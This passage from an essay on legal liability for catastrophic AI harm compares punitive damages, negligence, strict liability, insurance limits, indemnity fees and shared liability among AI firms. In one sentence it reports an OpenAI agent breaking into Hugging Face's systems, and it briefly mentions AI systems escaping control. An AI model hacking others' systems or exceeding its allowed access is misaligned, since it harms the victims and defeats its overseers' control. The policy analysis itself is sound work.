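Another weakness of Weil's proposal is that it is "oblique", since a company that spends money on reducing U gets nothing back unless a future jury notices and lowers its estimate. With Hanson's list, engineers at least know which traits will cost money, even if some of them are the wrong traits.

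### What US law would have to change

Weil regards strict liability for advanced AI as a fairly modest extension of existing law, though courts are unlikely to make it on their own. His punitive damages proposal would be a much bigger change because, like Hanson's, it drops the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. Courts could not easily drop that requirement for AI alone, so a judge who accepted Weil's argument would be changing punitive damages for every kind of case. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory, and Weil does not expect them to do so now.

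There is also no precedent for charging a company for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Courts usually award punitive damages when a defendant has already done great harm, most of which will never lead to a successful lawsuit. In Weil's clinical trial example, most of the award would be for harm that nobody suffered.

A statute could deal with both problems, but it could not override the due process limit on punitive damages, and the punitive damages in the clinical trial are 200 times compensation. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, and argues that a statute might address much of the concern by warning companies in advance. If so, Hanson's version has an advantage, because a company could work out its likely bill from the statute, even though his multiples can be just as large.

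Another obstacle to the $80 billion figure is that in almost every state, the survivors of someone who dies can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who lost it. Taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero, since there would be no medical bills and no grieving relatives. Weil doubts that a court would apply it so literally, but he would like legislatures to change it.

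Weil concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. But if politicians are seriously considering bans and pauses on AI development, a rule that makes companies pay for the risks they create may look moderate by comparison.

### Can negligence reach the decision to build?

Weil argues for strict liability partly because of the limits of negligence law. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. A court will ask how carefully the driver drove, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Weil argues that a court would likewise look for a missing safety test but would not ask whether a company should have built the AI system at all. Weil developed the argument in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. If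 a system does harm through behavior that current science can't predict or prevent, the company hasn't failed to take any reasonable precaution, so a negligence claim fails.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes how courts behave. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless, and courts have treated similar decisions that way. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't play there without creating a substantial risk. Society accepts unnecessary car trips, so judges don't second-guess them, but it has not similarly accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious harm nobody can prevent.

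Ramakrishnan also looked for AI companies that had defended themselves in such lawsuits by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did, and found none. In each case the company claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

Weil also argues that a victim must prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury, and because AI systems are so opaque, it may be impossible to show that one more test would have caught the problem. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving victims, as they have for people who say that a proper warning would have saved them.

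I find Ramakrishnan more persuasive about what a court could do than about what companies can rely on, because the SUV cases show that judges sometimes keep these questions from juries.

Ramakrishnan thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it admitted it could not reduce a serious risk and released the system anyway. If that is right, Weil's scheme also has a better chance of meeting the recklessness requirement. But a court would still have no precedent for basing the size of punitive damages on a catastrophe that never happened.

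### Laws in force

No US law in force in early December 2026 appears to adopt the extra damages that Hanson or Weil proposes, or to impose strict liability on AI developers in general. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers, and it is unsettled whether AI models count as products, which would subject developers to some stricter rules.

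A few California laws resemble parts of the two schemes. One prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That would matter in the cases Hanson has in mind, but the victim must still prove the rest of the claim. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A third requires frontier AI developers to have safety protocols for systems that might, without meaningful human oversight, do things that would count as murder, extortion or theft if a person did them. This partly overlaps with Hanson's list, but the law uses planning and reporting requirements instead of damages.

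Proposals have multiplied since an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that existing tort law offers a framework for making developers pay. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators of both parties were pushing for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. In November, The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) still described strict liability as a reform lawmakers had yet to make.

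## Who would pay when the damages exceed a company's wealth?

After a near miss there are still victims and courts, but the company may not have the money. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people who cannot lose more than they own do too many dangerous things and take too little care in doing them. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

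In the model, x is the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, H is the harm, and A is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. If H is larger than A, a company that is under strict liability and cares only about its average result will instead minimize x + p(x) × A. If its assets are a fortieth of the harm, it will spend another dollar on safety only when that dollar prevents at least $40 of expected harm.

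### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan considers an AI developer with $5 billion whose system has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The developer can reduce that chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. Each cost below is the price of the precaution plus the expected damages under strict liability.

| Precaution | Chance of disaster | Cost to the company | Cost to the company if $25 billion is collectable | Cost to society |
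|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $500 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $260 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $175 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $225 million | $400 million |

With only its own $5 billion at stake, the company does best by choosing the cheapest precaution, even though the most expensive one is best for society. If the company must also carry a $20 billion insurance policy, and the insurer sets a fair premium for each level of precaution, the company chooses the $50 million option. It would choose the $200 million option only if more than $37.5 billion were collectable.

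### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend a negligence rule. Under strict liability, a careful company is less likely to have a disaster but still loses everything if one happens. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so it can protect its $5 billion by being careful, even if the damages would exceed its wealth. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

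The figures support this only up to a point. If a court accepts the $50 million precaution as reasonable care, the company will take it, because the cheapest precaution would cost $60 million on average, including damages. But a court that compared the costs and harms correctly would require the $200 million precaution. The company would then save money by taking the cheapest precaution and risking a negligence verdict, so the stricter court would get less safety. No rule that can take at most $5 billion from this company would make it worth spending $200 million, since doing nothing costs it only $100 million on average. Negligence would make the $200 million precaution worthwhile for companies with more than $30 billion, which is not much lower than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

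Ramakrishnan says the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk, and concedes that the problem remains severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that, in theory, the advantage can reverse when care costs money, as it usually does for a company. One reason is that a company facing bankruptcy pays for care partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect. In Ramakrishnan's example, however, this effect changes the company's costs by less than $1 million and does not change its choice.

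### Do near-miss penalties help?

Penalties for near misses put the company's $5 billion at risk more often. Suppose that near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, and that each precaution reduces both in proportion. The right penalty for a near miss is then a tenth of $200 billion, or $20 billion. The company can pay only a quarter of that, but its chance of bankruptcy from a near miss is 10% with the cheapest precaution and 1% with the most expensive. Leaving aside the disaster itself, its expected costs, including the precaution, are $510 million with the cheapest and $250 million with the most expensive, so it chooses the most expensive. With these figures, it makes that choice whenever near misses are more than 7.5 times as likely as the disaster.

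The penalty can change the company's behavior even if nobody could collect all of it, which supports Hanson's near-miss reply. But the company would still take on too many risky projects. With the best precaution, the system costs society $400 million but the company only $250 million, so a company that expected to earn $300 million from it would go ahead.

Near-miss penalties are less effective against a second problem that Ramakrishnan raises. A company that has caused enormous harm may have a strong incentive to "gamble for resurrection" before the court decides the case. Suppose a company with $5 billion expects to lose a $20 billion lawsuit. It could rush out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $30 billion and a 90% chance of losing all its money. On average that loses $1.5 billion, but it gives the owners a 10% chance of keeping $15 billion, and if they do nothing they will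 be left with nothing. If the new model also harms someone, the owners won't lose any more than they already expected to.

Large penalties for near misses would leave companies owing more than they are worth after accidents that did little damage. Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence liability might restrain a company somewhat, because a jury could hold its later recklessness against it, but thinks any liability will have this effect to some extent.

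### What compulsory insurance would add

Hanson would require companies to carry insurance, but his post doesn't say how much. His formula has no maximum because the harm has none, so lawmakers would have to choose a limit.

Shavell's analysis explains why a company would not buy enough insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 bought a policy covering $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Compulsory insurance fixes this, and because companies must pay the premium before they start, it also discourages activities that are not worth their risk. In the model, full compulsory insurance produces the best level of care if insurers can see how careful the company is. Otherwise the company takes no care at all, because being careful doesn't lower its premium and the insurer pays for any accident.

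If an insurer paid the whole award and could not tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, the extra damages under Hanson's rule would do little to deter carelessness. Shavell expected insurers to find equipment easier to check than behavior, and much of AI safety depends on behavior, such as how thoroughly a company tests a model and whether anyone reads the logs.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) is more optimistic, citing nuclear power. Nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants. One insurance mutual also requires its members to join an industry body that conducts its own inspections. When a utility once ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's firing. Trout expects insurers to monitor AI developers closely too, because disasters are too rare to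 provide a claims history to rely on. The comparison is encouraging about insurers' motives, but engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how an AI system might escape control.

### How much can insurers cover?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, which requires combining several of the largest policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research. Weil said on AXRP that no plausible policy would cover a million deaths, which if anything understates the problem. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, about nine times the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers. That surplus, roughly the money they hold beyond their expected obligations,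 is about $1.1 trillion.

Actual cover may be much smaller. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap each claim well below the policy's total. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

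Weil's formula charges $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. That is four times Trout's $20 billion limit, so insurance could not make the full amount collectable. If a system has a 1% chance of a near miss, a $20 billion penalty gives the company an expected cost of $200 million. Under Weil's formula, that is the right charge for a one-in-400-million chance of extinction, and it is too small for any greater risk.

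Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so each could pay a $20 billion award without going bankrupt, and perhaps even $80 billion. Smaller developers probably could not pay $20 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, unless the disaster had scared them off. These judgments rest on finances from mid-2025 and are already dated, but the same liability rule will still deter a rich company more than a poor one.

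Trout was also surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. The race for market share, overconfident founders and the cost of safety research that also benefits rivals seemed at least as important. Trout asked whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, and guessed that they would not. This is plausible for disasters of about that size, but even the richest companies are judgment-proof when damages reach the trillions.

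### One guess at the results

McCluskey's *Foom Liability* proposed in 2023 that the world's most ambitious laboratories carry roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. Only the bottom of that range is within Trout's limit. McCluskey also gave rough probabilities for what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents.

| Scenario | Main result | Probability |
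|---|---|---|
| Leaky ban | Risky training slows by one to five years, but clever startups evade the rule | 55% |
| Full speed ahead | Companies pay, insure themselves or avoid the rule, and little changes | 20% |
| Goldilocks | Development slows by a year or two and safety research increases | 10% |
| Oligopoly | Only a few large companies can afford cover | 10% |
| Permanent ban | Insurers refuse cover and governments enforce the requirement strictly | 5% |

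In the Goldilocks scenario, insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy covering the most reputable laboratories, and after 18 months they sell several for $3 billion each. McCluskey put the overall chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, and still thought that a great deal given the danger. These numbers are one blogger's intuitions. But the most likely scenario depends on the difficulty of writing a rule that distinguishes dangerous software from safe software before anything has gone wrong, a practical problem that the formulas leave out.

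### Paying before the disaster

A company pays damages only after something has gone wrong, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay them. It pays insurance premiums in advance, but an insurer charges only for claims it might have to pay. Nobody would file a claim after human extinction, so an insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for extinction risk only indirectly, through premiums that cover the penalties the insurer expects for near misses.

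Trout's earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposed charging developers for the risk directly, through a fee before each training run. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay the fee into a public indemnity program, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. Trout argues that governments already bear this risk for nothing, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help or let a vital industry collapse. The fee would also discourage recklessness, and a company couldn't escape it through bankruptcy, because it would have to pay before it could start training.

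The difficulty is setting the fee. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honesty about questions nobody can check, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which respondents give their own answer and also predict what others will say. They earn the most for answers that prove more common than people predicted. If most others answer honestly, a respondent's best strategy is to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

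Even honest experts can be wrong. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would again mean a charge of $80 billion, but a one-in-a-billion chance would mean only $80 million. The first charge would stop almost any training run, while a large developer might barely notice the second. The program does not need a near miss, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant, but it relies completely on the kind of risk estimate that Hanson wanted to keep out of policy. The indemnity would be worthless after an extinction, as Trout acknowledges, so only the fee would matter, and it would work as a tax.

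### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would instead make other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the state associations through which American insurers cover the obligations of a member that fails. To limit recklessness, Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend all its own money first, although lawmakers might want exceptions, for example if bankruptcy would transfer its technology to less scrupulous owners.

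In the $200 billion example, rivals would owe $195 billion. The victims would be much better off, but the responsible company would still lose only $5 billion, so it would still prefer the cheapest precaution. Any improvement in safety would have to come from its rivals. The most expensive precaution would cut their expected bill from $1.95 billion to $195 million. That saves them far more than the extra $190 million it costs, so they could pay for it themselves and still benefit. For this reason, Friedman expects companies to agree on shared safety practices and outside audits, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to make these agreements easier.

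Rivals who share liability for a secretive competitor may not be able to see what it is doing or make it accept their terms. The industry's combined wealth could probably pay for another Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, but not for another coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Shared liability is still a promise to pay afterward. It could help to collect an $80 billion near-miss penalty, but only if the law made rivals share penalties for harm that never happened.

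### Fines, insurance and bounties

Hanson has a broader plan for criminal law, which others have connected with extinction risk. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* proposes that everyone carry insurance against legal penalties, nearly all punishments be fines, and private bounty hunters compete to find and prove violations. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at the social harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the costs of enforcement. The insurer and its client would bear the full expected cost of the crime and could agree on how to prevent it, for example through monitoring or limits on what the client may do.

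Bounties could help expose near misses that companies hide, because an employee with proof could earn a large reward. But Hanson wrote the plan only for criminal law, and the minimum insurance cover he suggests is a few million dollars. If a company took a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would be at least $800 billion, 40 times what insurers could cover. Hanson also warns that a large gap between the bounty and the fine can encourage people to create crimes, and an employee who provoked an AI system into misbehaving could do real damage.

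The website Extinction Bounties, by another author, applies the plan to dangerous research. It leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, and proposes jail for offenders who cannot pay even after losing their homes and savings. Shavell also listed criminal penalties among the remedies for people with too few assets for liability to deter them, though he noted that such penalties are costly to impose. Ramakrishnan suggests a milder version, in which directors would be personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators. All these penalties would fall on the people who make the decisions, whatever the company is worth. But nobody could prosecute them after an extinction, so the crime would have to be the dangerous research itself, which would make the plan much more like an ordinary ban.
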